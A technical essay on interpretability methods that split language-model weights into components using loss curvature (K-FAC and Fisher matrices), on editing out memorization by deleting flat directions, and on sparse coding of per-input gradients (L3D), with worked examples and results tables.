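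A neuron with a small activation can still matter, because its effect is its activation times the vector it writes. An activation of 0.1 with a vector of length 20 contributes four times as much as an activation of 1 with a vector of length 0.5. Many tiny contributions can also add up if they point the same way. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) warns that suppressing a large fraction of a trained model's small activations may destabilise its representations, and adds neurons to compensate. So a list of neurons with large activations is only a guess at S(x) until the researcher has run the model with only those neurons.

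Low overlap can also come from redundancy. Suppose a later layer needs a signal of at least 1, and neurons a and b each supply 1 on every input. The smallest set needs only one of them. A search might keep a for one input and b for the next, which gives an overlap of zero even though the model does the same thing both times. Removing either neuron alone has no effect, just as if both were unused, but removing both breaks the output, so joint removals are necessary to tell redundant units from unused ones.

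Testing one input's set on another input is also more informative than counting the members the two sets share. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between the top 5 percent of connections for variants of one task, well above the chance value of 0.03. But in one case with an overlap of 0.46, one variant's circuit scored 39 percent for faithfulness to the model on another variant's prompts, while that other variant's own circuit scored 93 percent. High overlap doesn't guarantee the same computation either. Earlier work had found that models can reuse the same components when doing the same task in different languages, but Franco and colleagues found signals specific to each language when a model did the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese.

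The evidence is fairly strong that the neurons in use vary between inputs, and weaker for attention heads. The computation could still have fixed parts. Suppose one mechanism is spread over 100 neurons and each input activates a different ten of them. The sets of active neurons would hardly overlap, but the same group of weights, covering all 100, would be in use every time. Li and Subramani tested features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active directions) in Gemma 2 2B and found them only slightly more consistent than neurons. This result is preliminary, comes from one model, and concerns directions in the activations, so groups of weights might still be more consistent.

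## Building weight components from averaged curvature

Groups of weights might be more consistent across inputs than single neurons are, but we first have to find the groups. One way is to sort the pieces of each weight matrix by average curvature, as Merullo, Vatsavaya, Bushnaq and Lewis did in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They then deleted the pieces with the lowest curvature and measured what the model could no longer do.

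### From activations and gradients to components

Take a weight matrix W with p rows and q columns. At each token position, let a be the activations that enter W and g the gradient of the loss with respect to what leaves it. The gradient for the weights themselves is then the matrix gaᵀ. An exact curvature matrix for W would compare every weight with every other, which takes (pq)² entries, or a trillion for a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000. K-FAC, an approximation that Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 for training networks, replaces it with two much smaller averages:

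A = ⟨aaᵀ⟩ and G = ⟨ggᵀ⟩

For the same matrix, A and G together have two million entries. Merullo and colleagues collected both from about 20 million tokens of text, using OLMo-2, a family of language models whose training data is public. They computed the gradients against tokens sampled from the model's own predictions instead of the tokens that came next in the text. The definition of the Fisher matrix requires this sampling, which also means the step needs no labels.

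The next step takes the eigenvectors of each average. Those of A, written v_j, are directions in the incoming activations, and the eigenvalue μ_j is the mean square of the activations along v_j. Those of G, written u_i, are directions on the output side, with eigenvalues λ_i that measure how strongly the loss responds there. Each pair gives a component u_i v_jᵀ, which reads from v_j and writes to u_i, and W is a weighted sum of all of them:

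W = Σ_ij C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

K-FAC estimates the curvature along a component as λ_i μ_j, the product of the averages of (u_iᵀg)² and (v_jᵀa)². The exact value is the average of their product, ⟨(u_iᵀg)² (v_jᵀa)²⟩. The estimate is exact if the two squared factors are uncorrelated across inputs.

Editing a matrix involves ranking the pairs by λ_i μ_j, keeping pairs from the top until they reach a chosen share of the total, and setting the other coefficients to zero. If G has eigenvalues 8 and 2 and A has 9 and 1, the four products are 72, 18, 8 and 2. A 60 percent threshold keeps only the first pair, and a 90 percent threshold keeps the first two. Keeping 60 percent of the curvature can therefore discard far more than 40 percent of the components, in this case three of the four.

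The ranking ignores the coefficient C_ij, which is how far the weights move when a component is deleted. By the quadratic estimate, the deletion raises the loss by about ½C_ij² λ_i μ_j. Deleting a component with curvature 72 and coefficient 0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.36, and deleting one with curvature 2 and coefficient 1 would raise it by about 1, yet the method deletes the second one first. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project to reproduce the method, also tries a modified ranking formula.

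### Deleting the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues were mainly interested in memorization, a model's ability to recite passages of its training text word for word. Before deleting anything, they checked whether memorized passages activate different parts of the spectrum than ordinary text does. At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of the 7-billion-parameter model, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23 percent stronger for memorized text than for ordinary text, while those along the most curved tenth were 26 percent stronger for ordinary text.

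They then edited the gate and up matrices (W_gate and W_up in the gated MLP formula) of layers 23 to 25, keeping 60 percent of the curvature. One test gave the model 64 tokens of a memorized training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. Another used memorized famous quotations that they had not used to tune the edit.

They compared two other edits, BalancedSubnet and one based on the singular value decomposition (SVD). BalancedSubnet trains a mask that switches off individual MLP weights, using examples of what the model should forget and what it should retain. The SVD splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size and needs no data.

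| Model and edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

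The curvature edit made the 7B model meaningfully worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by about 0.18. The model's ten most likely next tokens also differed more from the original's than they did after the BalancedSubnet edit.

The curvature edit removed far more of the quotations than BalancedSubnet, which suggests that it affected something common to recitation in general. But the SVD edit did about as well on the 7B model without measuring any curvature. The SVD edit changed different matrices in a different layer (layer 21), so the table doesn't directly compare the two ways of splitting a matrix. A fairer comparison comes from an image model trained with random labels on 10 percent of its pictures. Both edits changed the same layers of that model and cut the recall of the wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. The curvature edit restored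 the correct label for 66.5 percent of those pictures, compared with 58.9 percent for the SVD edit. It also raised accuracy on new pictures from 67.0 to 71.7 percent, compared with 67.8 percent for the SVD edit. Curvature therefore seems to add something, though the language results alone would be weak evidence for this.

The method also involves some supervision. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by a search that used known memorized passages, as they acknowledge in a footnote. In the image models, the separation between curved and flat directions depended strongly on weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, so the same procedure may sort the weights of two similar models quite differently.

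### Which tasks needed the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues found that deleting the directions also impaired some abilities other than recitation. The edited 7B model's accuracy was 95 to 106 percent of the original's on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on open-book questions, where the prompt supplies a source. It fell to 74 to 86 percent on closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its weights, and to 66 to 74 percent on mathematics that relies heavily on arithmetic.

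Some of the individual results are more informative than these ranges:

| Task (accuracy, percent) | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

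BalancedSubnet is a useful control because it left the model with about the same perplexity as the curvature edit did. It did much less damage to arithmetic and closed-book recall, so general deterioration probably doesn't explain the curvature edit's losses on those tasks. BalancedSubnet damaged other tasks, including a word-sorting task that the curvature edit did not harm. The last three rows come from BigBench-Hard, a set of 27 tasks. The curvature edit kept 95 percent of the original accuracy across the set, but this average obscures a three-fifths drop in accuracy on multistep arithmetic.

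In one GSM8K problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model's reasoning matched the original's word for word until the final sum, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit also affected some facts more than others. In a dataset of factual relations, accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed, while accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent relative to the original model. Accuracy generally fell more for rarer relations, although the researchers ranked rarity using approximate frequencies from a different model.

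These losses are the best experimental evidence so far for the averaging objection. The sharp directions of individual examples point different ways and largely cancel in the average, so a component with low average curvature may still be needed to explain a particular input. In the sheep problem, for example, the model gets the sum wrong when it has only the high-curvature components.

The ranking is still somewhat informative about individual tasks, since tasks whose activations fell more heavily on the flat directions tended to lose more accuracy. Mathematics resembled recitation in this respect, and open-book questions resembled ordinary text. This pattern covers only a handful of tasks, and the researchers say they can only speculate about its cause. The model may have memorized individual sums, or the flat directions may hold a precise general method for arithmetic that few inputs require.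 Exact calculation may also be easier to disrupt than logic. Deleting an equal amount of weight in random directions would help test the last explanation.

Even if the arithmetic involved were only memorized sums, the flat half of the spectrum would not be one mechanism. It supports reciting unrelated passages, recalling some rare facts and doing some arithmetic, and the edit removes them all together. We can't safely treat its individual components as mechanisms either. Merullo and colleagues warn that their smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable, and when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the data hardly determine which directions in their plane are the eigenvectors. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, says the edit reduces memorization while preserving reasoning. That is accurate for logic puzzles but not for arithmetic.

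### What later work adds about layers, data and attention

The decomposition covered only MLP matrices, so these experiments don't test whether curvature finds useful parts in attention. The one follow-up that does, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026), used much smaller models and computed the exact Fisher matrix for each layer instead of the K-FAC approximation. The transformer had three blocks and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Over a long training run, it first got better at rules it had never seen, then got worse as it memorized the fixed set of training rules.

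In the second block's MLP, keeping only the most curved directions improved performance on new rules, recovering roughly half of what the model had lost since its best point. Doing the same in that block's attention layer hurt performance on both old and new rules, so the flat directions there evidently mattered for both. A split by curvature may therefore mean something different in attention than in an MLP, although a toy model is weak evidence about large ones.

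Bernstein and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 500 extra images of pure noise, each with an arbitrary label. Keeping only about the top 45 directions in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on the real images but less than 30 percent on the noise. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as more directions were kept, so no cut-off separated them.

When the network had memorized real pictures with wrong labels, the result depended on which data the researchers used to measure curvature. Across all layers, the top directions favoured the true labels when the researchers measured curvature only on correctly labelled pictures, but not when they used the full training set. A decomposition of this kind is therefore fixed only after someone chooses the dataset, and here the better choice required knowing in advance which examples were mislabelled.

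They also point out that curvature, which guides the edit, measures the effect of small changes to the weights, whereas a deletion can be a large change. They suggest that a large change in the weights may still be a small change in what the model computes, but they leave this open.

Other researchers change models along the flat directions to preserve existing abilities. *CrispEdit* (2026) inserts new knowledge into a model while restricting the change to directions of low curvature. *CurvDelta* (2026) restricts fine-tuning in a similar way and derives a bound on the damage that depends on the curvature and the size of the change. These methods are consistent with the lost arithmetic because a small change along a direction is much milder than deleting everything the model has stored there. Averaging remains a problem even with the bound, because an ability gets little protection if few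 of the inputs used to measure curvature involve it.

Curvature has also been tested as a way to group subcomponents that another method has already found, and it did worse than coactivation, which measures whether the network needs two subcomponents on the same inputs. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* found that coactivation sorted the subcomponents of small residual MLPs into known mechanisms better than a similarity measure based on the Fisher matrix, contrary to Mayner's prediction. Coactivation also remained the preferred measure over K-FAC for the 67-million-parameter language model described earlier. For grouping, these results favour a measure that keeps track of individual inputs, but they don't show that curvature is a bad way to split a matrix in the first place.

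### The earlier case for loss geometry

Researchers proposed finding a network's parts through the shape of its loss before the memorization experiments. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) noted that many different settings of the weights can compute the same function, which they call degeneracy. Weights that can change without affecting the function obscure the structure of those that do affect it, so the researchers proposed descriptions of a network that ignore such changes.

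Ordinary training loss is a poor guide to this freedom, because two different functions can have the same average loss. They replaced it with a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ_x ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

Here θ* is the network's actual weights, where L_B is zero by construction, even if training stopped early. Any other weights for which L_B is exactly zero give the same output as θ* on every input in the dataset. But in practice researchers have to accept values slightly above zero, and because L_B is an average, it can be small even when the output changes a lot on a few inputs.

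Curvature can also miss interactions between directions. One of their examples is the loss w₁²w₂² at the point where both weights are zero. The curvature there is zero in every direction, and moving either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but moving both to 1 raises it to 1. The two redundant neurons in the previous section pose the same problem, and in both cases the interaction shows up only when a test changes both together.

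Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues identified three internal sources of degeneracy. First, if a layer's activations never vary along some direction, the weights that read from that direction are free to change. Similarly, the gradients passed back to a layer may have no component along some direction. The third source, which bears directly on gates, arises when several ReLU neurons switch on and off together on every input in the dataset. The whole block then shares one switch, and only the product of its incoming and outgoing weights matters.

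Suppose two such neurons have pre-activations 3 and 5 and outgoing weights 2 and 1, so they contribute 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. We can replace the first neuron with one whose pre-activation is the sum of the two, 8, and change the outgoing weights to 2 and −1. The contribution is still 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, and it is zero when both original neurons are off. The individual neurons are therefore an arbitrary choice of parts, and the block is the better unit. But if an unusual input gives the original neurons pre-activations of 3 and −5, the original pair contributes 6 and the new pair contributes 0.

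Two attention heads with identical patterns have the same freedom, since part of one head's value matrix can move to the other's if the output matrices compensate. This was an early answer to the objection about input-dependent computation, because it defines each fixed group by the single gate or pattern that controls it. The researchers recognise that exact synchrony is unlikely in real models, and they count neurons as approximately synchronised if the neurons differ meaningfully on only a few datapoints. This brings back the problem of rare inputs.

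The method built on this theory assumes that activations and gradients can be averaged separately and that layers can be treated one at a time, as K-FAC does. It uses the two averages to derive new coordinates for the activations in each layer. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a variant that looks only one layer ahead. Compared with principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), the variant gave more relevant features on a modular addition model and an image classifier. On two language models, GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M, its features were no easier to interpret and still interacted densely.

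The assumptions may be partly responsible, as may the choice to allow no more features than a layer has dimensions. When Braun and colleagues proposed parameter components the following year, they still looked for degeneracy but no longer required it to hold over the whole dataset. Their method finds the inputs on which each direction can be deleted.

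## Finding what the average over inputs has hidden

The Fisher matrix averages one term for each sampled input and output, so we can see what the average hides by looking at the terms separately. Let g be the gradient of a sampled output's log-probability with respect to the weights. The sample contributes the matrix ggᵀ, whose curvature along a unit direction v is (vᵀg)². This is largest when v points along g and zero when v is perpendicular to g, so the matrix has rank one. Each term therefore identifies one direction in the weights, and we know which input it came from.

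The average, F = ⟨ggᵀ⟩, discards that link. If the rows of a matrix M are the gradients of n samples, F equals MᵀM/n. Multiplying M on the left by a rotation matrix Q mixes the gradients of different inputs but doesn't change F, because QᵀQ is the identity. Infinitely many sets of gradients therefore have the same average. The eigenvectors of F correspond to one such set, in which all the nonzero gradients are perpendicular, but a network's mechanisms need not be perpendicular.

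### Two kinds of input in one plane

Suppose a model handles two equally common kinds of input, and each kind depends on one direction in the weights. The gradients for the two kinds, g₁ and g₂, point along these directions. They have length 1 and lie at 0 and 60 degrees in some plane. Their average, ½g₁g₁ᵀ + ½g₂g₂ᵀ, has eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, with eigenvectors at 30 and 120 degrees. These are the directions of g₁ + g₂ and g₂ − g₁, so neither eigenvector is the direction of a mechanism. The two mechanisms are equally strong, but the eigenvalues suggest a major one and a minor one. Both kinds of input have the same curvature along each eigenvector, so neither eigenvector belongs to one kind more than the other.

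Braun and colleagues' definition of a component requires a slightly different direction, one that affects one kind of input but not the other. Such a direction is perpendicular to the other kind's gradient, so it lies at −30 degrees for the first kind and 90 degrees for the second. The eigenvectors don't point in these directions either.

If the first kind makes up a share p of the inputs and the angle between the gradients is φ, the eigenvalues are

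½ (1 ± √(1 − 4p(1 − p) sin²φ))

When the gradients are perpendicular, the eigenvalues reduce to p and 1 − p. They are equal when the two mechanisms are equally frequent, as in the earlier example with u and v. Real data rarely make them exactly equal, so small chance deviations determine the directions of the eigenvectors. If the measured matrix has 0.505 and 0.495 on its diagonal and 0.005 off it, the eigenvectors lie 22.5 degrees away from the two mechanisms.

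With perpendicular gradients and a 99 to 1 split, the eigenvectors match the mechanisms, but their eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01. The rare mechanism looks almost flat on average, although its curvature on the inputs that use it is 1, the same as the common mechanism's. Even an edit that keeps 99 percent of the total curvature would delete it. If the deletion moves the weights by 2 along that direction, the quadratic estimate of the rise in loss is ½ × 2² × 1 = 2 on the rare inputs, but only 0.02 on average. The same average curvature of 0.01 could also come from a direction that every input depends on slightly, with a gradient component of 0.1.

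### What K-FAC loses in addition

The averages above were exact, but K-FAC discards more information because it averages activations and gradients separately before multiplying them. Let a be the activations that enter a weight matrix and b the gradient at its output (g in the earlier K-FAC formulas). On one sample, the curvature for the weight from input j to output i is b_i² a_j².

Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs. On half the samples, a and b both equal e₁ = (1, 0), and on the other half they both equal e₂ = (0, 1).

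| Weight | Curvature when a = b = e₁ | Curvature when a = b = e₂ | True average | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

K-FAC gets the total right but assigns half of it to two weights that have no effect on any sample. It would give the same four values if e₁ activations always came with e₂ gradients, because it doesn't keep track of which gradient each input's gates let through.

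Gated layers create such links by design. In a gated MLP, the gradient that reaches a neuron's entry in W_up x is multiplied by the neuron's gate, which the layer computes from the same activations x. The gradient for W_gate depends on x in a similar way. W_up and W_gate are the two matrices that Merullo and colleagues edited in their language models.

In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) state that K-FAC treats products of two activations as statistically independent of products of two gradients. They call this "a major approximation" and expect that no realistic set of assumptions would make it exact. Their formula for the error depends on higher-order cumulants, which measure dependence among three or more variables beyond what pairwise correlations explain. These cumulants are zero if the activations and gradients jointly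 follow a Gaussian distribution, but a gate that is exactly zero on many inputs makes the distribution far from Gaussian.

K-FAC still seemed fairly accurate on the paper's example, a partly trained digit classifier with four hidden layers of 20 smooth neurons each. It reproduced the coarse structure of the exact Fisher matrix. The summed error was 2,894, reasonably close to the upper bound of 4,135 from the cumulants, which supports the paper's account of where the error comes from. This result is weak evidence about the error in a large gated model.

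Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, write the exact curvature of a linear layer as a sum over data points, each with its own activation matrix and gradient matrix. K-FAC averages the two kinds of matrix separately, which adds no error if either is the same for every data point. A deep linear network has no gates, so when it is trained with squared error, the gradient's path back to a layer is the same for every input. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) notes that K-FAC is exact in that case. With nonlinear activation functions, it is only an approximation. Gates are therefore one source of the error, though in a language model the output probabilities also make the gradients vary with the input.

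A common correction, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each component from the actual gradients. In the example, it gives the right values of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5 if the directions are e₁ and e₂. But both of K-FAC's averages have tied eigenvalues here, so the calculation could also return directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Each of the four components built from those directions has a true curvature of 0.25, so the correction would change nothing. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that EK-FAC rescales the directions but cannot rotate them.

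### How large the error is in trained networks

Hong and colleagues also measured how much each step of the approximation adds to the error. They trained small MLPs with smooth activations on 8-by-8 images of digits and divided the difference between the exact Hessian and K-FAC into four parts. The shares below are for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons.

| Source of the error | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
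|---|---|---|
| Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| Dropping curvature between layers | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| Using K-FAC's directions | 26.8% | 50.7% |
| Using K-FAC's values along those directions | 58.1% | 41.0% |

The total error shrank with training, but a larger share of the remaining error came from the directions, which EK-FAC can't correct. The error measure uses the inverse of the approximate matrix, so it probably gives extra weight to flat directions. That makes it relevant to an edit that deletes flat directions, but the networks tested had no attention or gated layers.

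A more recent paper, *Mind the Approximation* (Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues, 2026), compared approximations such as K-FAC with the empirical Fisher matrix of an image transformer, DeiT-B. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the true labels instead of sampled ones. When K-FAC treated each token position as a separate sample, as Merullo and colleagues' calculation for language models did, its cosine similarity to this matrix was only 0.12. A value of 1 would mean that the two matrices match up to scale.

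The independence assumption explains only part of K-FAC's low score. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so the gradient for one prediction is a sum over tokens, and its Fisher term includes products between terms from different tokens. This version of K-FAC drops those products. A variant that first sums over tokens scored 0.13. Shampoo², which fits a single product of two matrices to the whole Fisher matrix without assuming independence, scored only 0.17. The reference matrix came from 2,000 images, so sampling noise probably lowered all three scores. But Thoma and colleagues found substantial dependence between activations and gradients within single tokens, which K-FAC ignores.

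The error can also reverse a comparison between tasks. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) measured how similar the Fisher matrices of different tasks were in the final layer of another image transformer, ViT-B/16. Similarities calculated by assuming independence correlated negatively with the exact ones, so in this model, tasks that looked more alike under the assumption tended to depend on less similar weights. The size of the error in the MLP layers of large language models remains uncertain.

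### Why one memorized passage is sharp and memorization is flat

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* says that memorized examples are sharp individually but flat when averaged together, because their separate directions "largely cancel in the average". The result is right, but in the Fisher matrix the curvature is diluted rather than cancelled. The curvature along v is the average of (vᵀg)², where g is the loss gradient on one example. These squares are never negative, so they can't cancel, but a large value from one example shrinks when averaged with small values from many others.

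Suppose one of a dataset's million inputs is a memorized passage with a private direction. The curvature along that direction is 100 on the passage and 0 on every other input, so its average is 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001. A shared direction with curvature 1 on every input has an average of 1. The private direction is therefore 10,000 times flatter than the shared one on average, even though it is 100 times sharper on the memorized passage. A thousand such passages, each with its own private direction, would together add only 0.1 to the total curvature.

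Averaging the Hessian over inputs can cancel curvature. Hong and colleagues explain that the Hessian is the sum of a matrix that coincides with the Fisher for standard losses and a residual that can be positive or negative. If one input has curvature +4 along a direction and another has −4, the average is zero even though the loss on each input is sensitive to that direction. An exact zero in the Fisher matrix is more informative, because it means that a small enough step in that direction has no first-order effect on any sampled output. The residual also shrinks as predictions become nearly perfect, so a well-memorized passage would have little to cancel even in the Hessian.

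Some of the evidence for sharpness at individual examples is indirect. Merullo and colleagues point out that two of the studies they cite measured curvature with respect to the model's inputs instead of its weights. They don't think the distinction matters for their point, but it does for anyone who wants to find the weights that a single passage uses.

Averaging still suits Merullo and colleagues' question, which was about structure that many inputs share. In the 60-degree example, the top eigenvector is a sensible choice for the single direction that matters most across both kinds of input, but it would poorly describe what the network computes on just one kind.

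Compression also suits an average, since one smaller set of weights has to serve every input. Thoma and colleagues found that DeiT-B had 75.9 percent accuracy after compression guided by the K-FAC version that scored 0.12, 67.0 percent with the version that scored 0.13, and 77.2 percent with Shampoo², which scored 0.17. So a closer match to the Fisher matrix did not reliably give a better compressed model, and a poor match could still be useful. These results would not justify calling the resulting components mechanisms.

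### Limits that remain with an exact Fisher matrix

Eigenvectors are perpendicular, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. Suppose three equally common kinds of input have unit-length gradients at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in one plane. The averaged matrix then has the value 0.5 in every direction, the same as for two equally common perpendicular mechanisms. Two eigenvectors can't match all three directions, and nothing in the matrix shows that there is a third.

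K-FAC builds all its components from far fewer directions than the weight matrix has dimensions. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million components, but they read from only 1,000 perpendicular directions. If superposition packs 3,000 features into the 1,000 input dimensions, most of the features can't have a reading direction of their own.

Curvature also describes only small changes to the weights, so it can miss a gate that flips under a larger change. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +1 from one component and −3 from another. Its pre-activation is −2, so it outputs zero, and small changes to either component don't affect that output. Both components therefore have zero measured curvature on this input. But deleting the second component raises the pre-activation to +1 and switches the neuron on. The second component was keeping the neuron off, and curvature measured at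 the original weights doesn't show this, even on this single input.

Confident predictions cause a smoother version of the same problem. Suppose a model gives the next word of a memorized passage a probability of 99.9 percent and a single alternative the remaining 0.1 percent. The curvature with respect to the gap between their scores is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Closing the gap, which is about 6.9, would raise the loss by about 0.69, but the quadratic estimate of that increase is only ½ × 0.001 × 6.9², or about 0.02. A passage that the model has memorized almost perfectly may therefore have little Fisher curvature even before averaging over other inputs dilutes it.

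### Checking for hidden structure

To see whether an average has merged different mechanisms, one can recompute the curvature on subsets of the data and compare the results. Sweeney defines Fisher alignment for this purpose, as the cosine between two Fisher matrices:

⟨F₁, F₂⟩ / (‖F₁‖ ‖F₂‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. It equals the average of (g₁ᵀg₂)² over pairs with one gradient from each subset, so it can be computed without building either matrix. For one weight matrix at one position, g₁ᵀg₂ is (a₁ᵀa₂)(b₁ᵀb₂), which keeps each activation paired with its own gradient. The same calculation within one subset gives the norms, provided it leaves out pairs of a gradient with itself.

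The alignment is 0 for the two perpendicular mechanisms and 0.25 for the pair at 60 degrees. Comparing subsets with each other is better than comparing them with the whole dataset, because the whole dataset contains each subset, which raises the alignment. In the perpendicular example, each half has an alignment of 0.71 with the pooled matrix, even though the halves have nothing in common.

For an edit that keeps the top k directions, one can also compare the subspaces that these directions span in each subset. Let the columns of U₁ and U₂ be the top k directions from the two subsets. The overlap ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²/k runs from 0 to 1, and two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an overlap of about k/d. This comparison is safer than matching eigenvectors one by one, because eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can rotate among themselves without changing the subspace they span.

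The choice of subsets matters more than the choice of score. A useful split separates inputs that might use different mechanisms, for example by task, sentence template or whether a particular gate is open. Two random halves contain the same mixture of inputs, so comparing them only shows how much noise to expect. In the four-weight example, splitting by gate makes K-FAC exact within each half, and averaging the two halves' estimates gives the correct 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled pictures, the top directions depended on the data used to measure curvature, so differences between subsets do occur in practice.

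Another check is to measure how strongly each direction responds to different types of input. Merullo and colleagues did this for groups of directions. In the layers they edited, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from OpenBookQA did. In the last layer of their image model, the most curved tenth responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary pictures as to memorized ones. These results are averages over large groups, so they could hide a single direction that one rare kind of input needs.

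They also measured only activations, which can mislead. Sweeney gave Llama-3.1-8B tasks with the same fixed prompt but different target words. The activations were identical across tasks, but training on one task helped some of the others more than the rest. Choosing a source task by activations alone gave the best one 20 percent of the time, no better than chance, while choosing by an estimate of Fisher alignment gave it 66.7 percent of the time. A better measurement is therefore (u_iᵀb)²(v_jᵀa)² for each component and type of input, where v_j is the direction the component reads from and u_i is the direction it writes to.

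The same records can show that a component is rare even when nobody has labelled the types. The test uses the ratio ⟨r²⟩/⟨r⟩², where r is the component's curvature on one sample and the brackets denote averages over samples. A component with curvature 1 on 1 percent of samples and 0 on the rest has a ratio of 0.01/0.0001, or 100. A component with curvature 0.01 on every sample has the same average curvature but a ratio of 1.

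These checks still use small changes, so they can't detect a component that keeps a neuron inactive. Detecting one requires deleting components entirely, both individually and together, on each type of input and comparing the change in output with the quadratic estimate.

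## Grouping weights from gradients kept separate by input

The checks just described compare averages over subsets of the data, so someone has to guess which subsets matter. A method can avoid the guess by keeping one gradient for each input and looking for directions in the weights that many of these gradients share.

### Sparse coding of gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, do this with a method they call L3D. They can't use the gradient of the change in the model's output, because at the trained weights the change is zero, its lowest possible value, and so its gradient is zero too. Instead, they measure the divergence D between the output on an input x and a reference output y_r, and take the gradient with respect to the weights W:

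g = ∇_W D(f(x, W), y_r)

The reference is the model's output on another randomly chosen input. Other options considered were a uniform output, which would favour directions that push outputs to extreme values, and the average output, which may resemble nothing the model produces.

L3D learns a fixed list of directions in the weights, which the paper calls subnetworks. A matrix V_in turns each gradient into one coefficient per subnetwork, a top-k step sets the smaller coefficients to zero, and a matrix V_out rebuilds the gradient from the rest. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the error

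‖g − V_out Λ V_in g‖ / ‖g‖

where Λ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coefficient kept and a 0 for each one dropped. The columns of V_out are the subnetworks. The top-k step pools a whole batch, so with 32 inputs, 100 subnetworks and k set to 10 percent, it keeps the 320 largest of 3,200 coefficients. Each input gets ten on average, but some get more than others.

This is sparse coding, which describes each item in a dataset with a few entries from a learned list. Taking the eigenvectors of the averaged gradient matrix is closer to principal component analysis, where the directions must be perpendicular and every gradient may use all of them. In the earlier example with gradients at 0 and 60 degrees, the best single eigenvector lies at 30 degrees and leaves an error half as long as each gradient. Sparse coding can represent both gradients exactly by giving each kind of input its own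 direction. It can also use more directions than there are dimensions.

The directions that rebuild the gradients are not necessarily the ones to edit. In the same example, a step along the first gradient also changes the output for the second kind of input, by half as much. A step along the direction at −30 degrees would leave the output for the second kind unchanged, but minimizing the reconstruction error does not push V_out toward that direction.

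L3D saves memory by storing each subnetwork in low-rank form. For a single weight matrix, this form (a Tucker decomposition) is a product PGQᵀ, where G is a small core matrix and P and Q are tall and thin. With a 25-by-25 core, storing a 250-by-250 matrix takes 13,125 numbers instead of 62,500. Chrisman and colleagues expect mechanisms to have lower rank than the full network because each one handles fewer features.

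### What L3D recovered

| Part decomposed | Subnetworks | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Toy autoencoder, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 19% |
| Toy network that mixes 10 inputs linearly | 10 | 6.4% |
| Toy network that squares each of 5 inputs | 5 | 32% |
| Attention block of a small language model | 100 | 40% |
| Convolutional block of an image model | 100 | 23% |

In the toy networks, each subnetwork matched the computation for one input. The linear mixing network is the best test of the three because its mechanisms share weights. Chrisman and colleagues read its coefficients off the subnetworks, and these agreed closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92). In another toy network, 30 inputs switched on and off in groups of five. L3D was given eight subnetworks, learned one for each of the six groups and left two unused.

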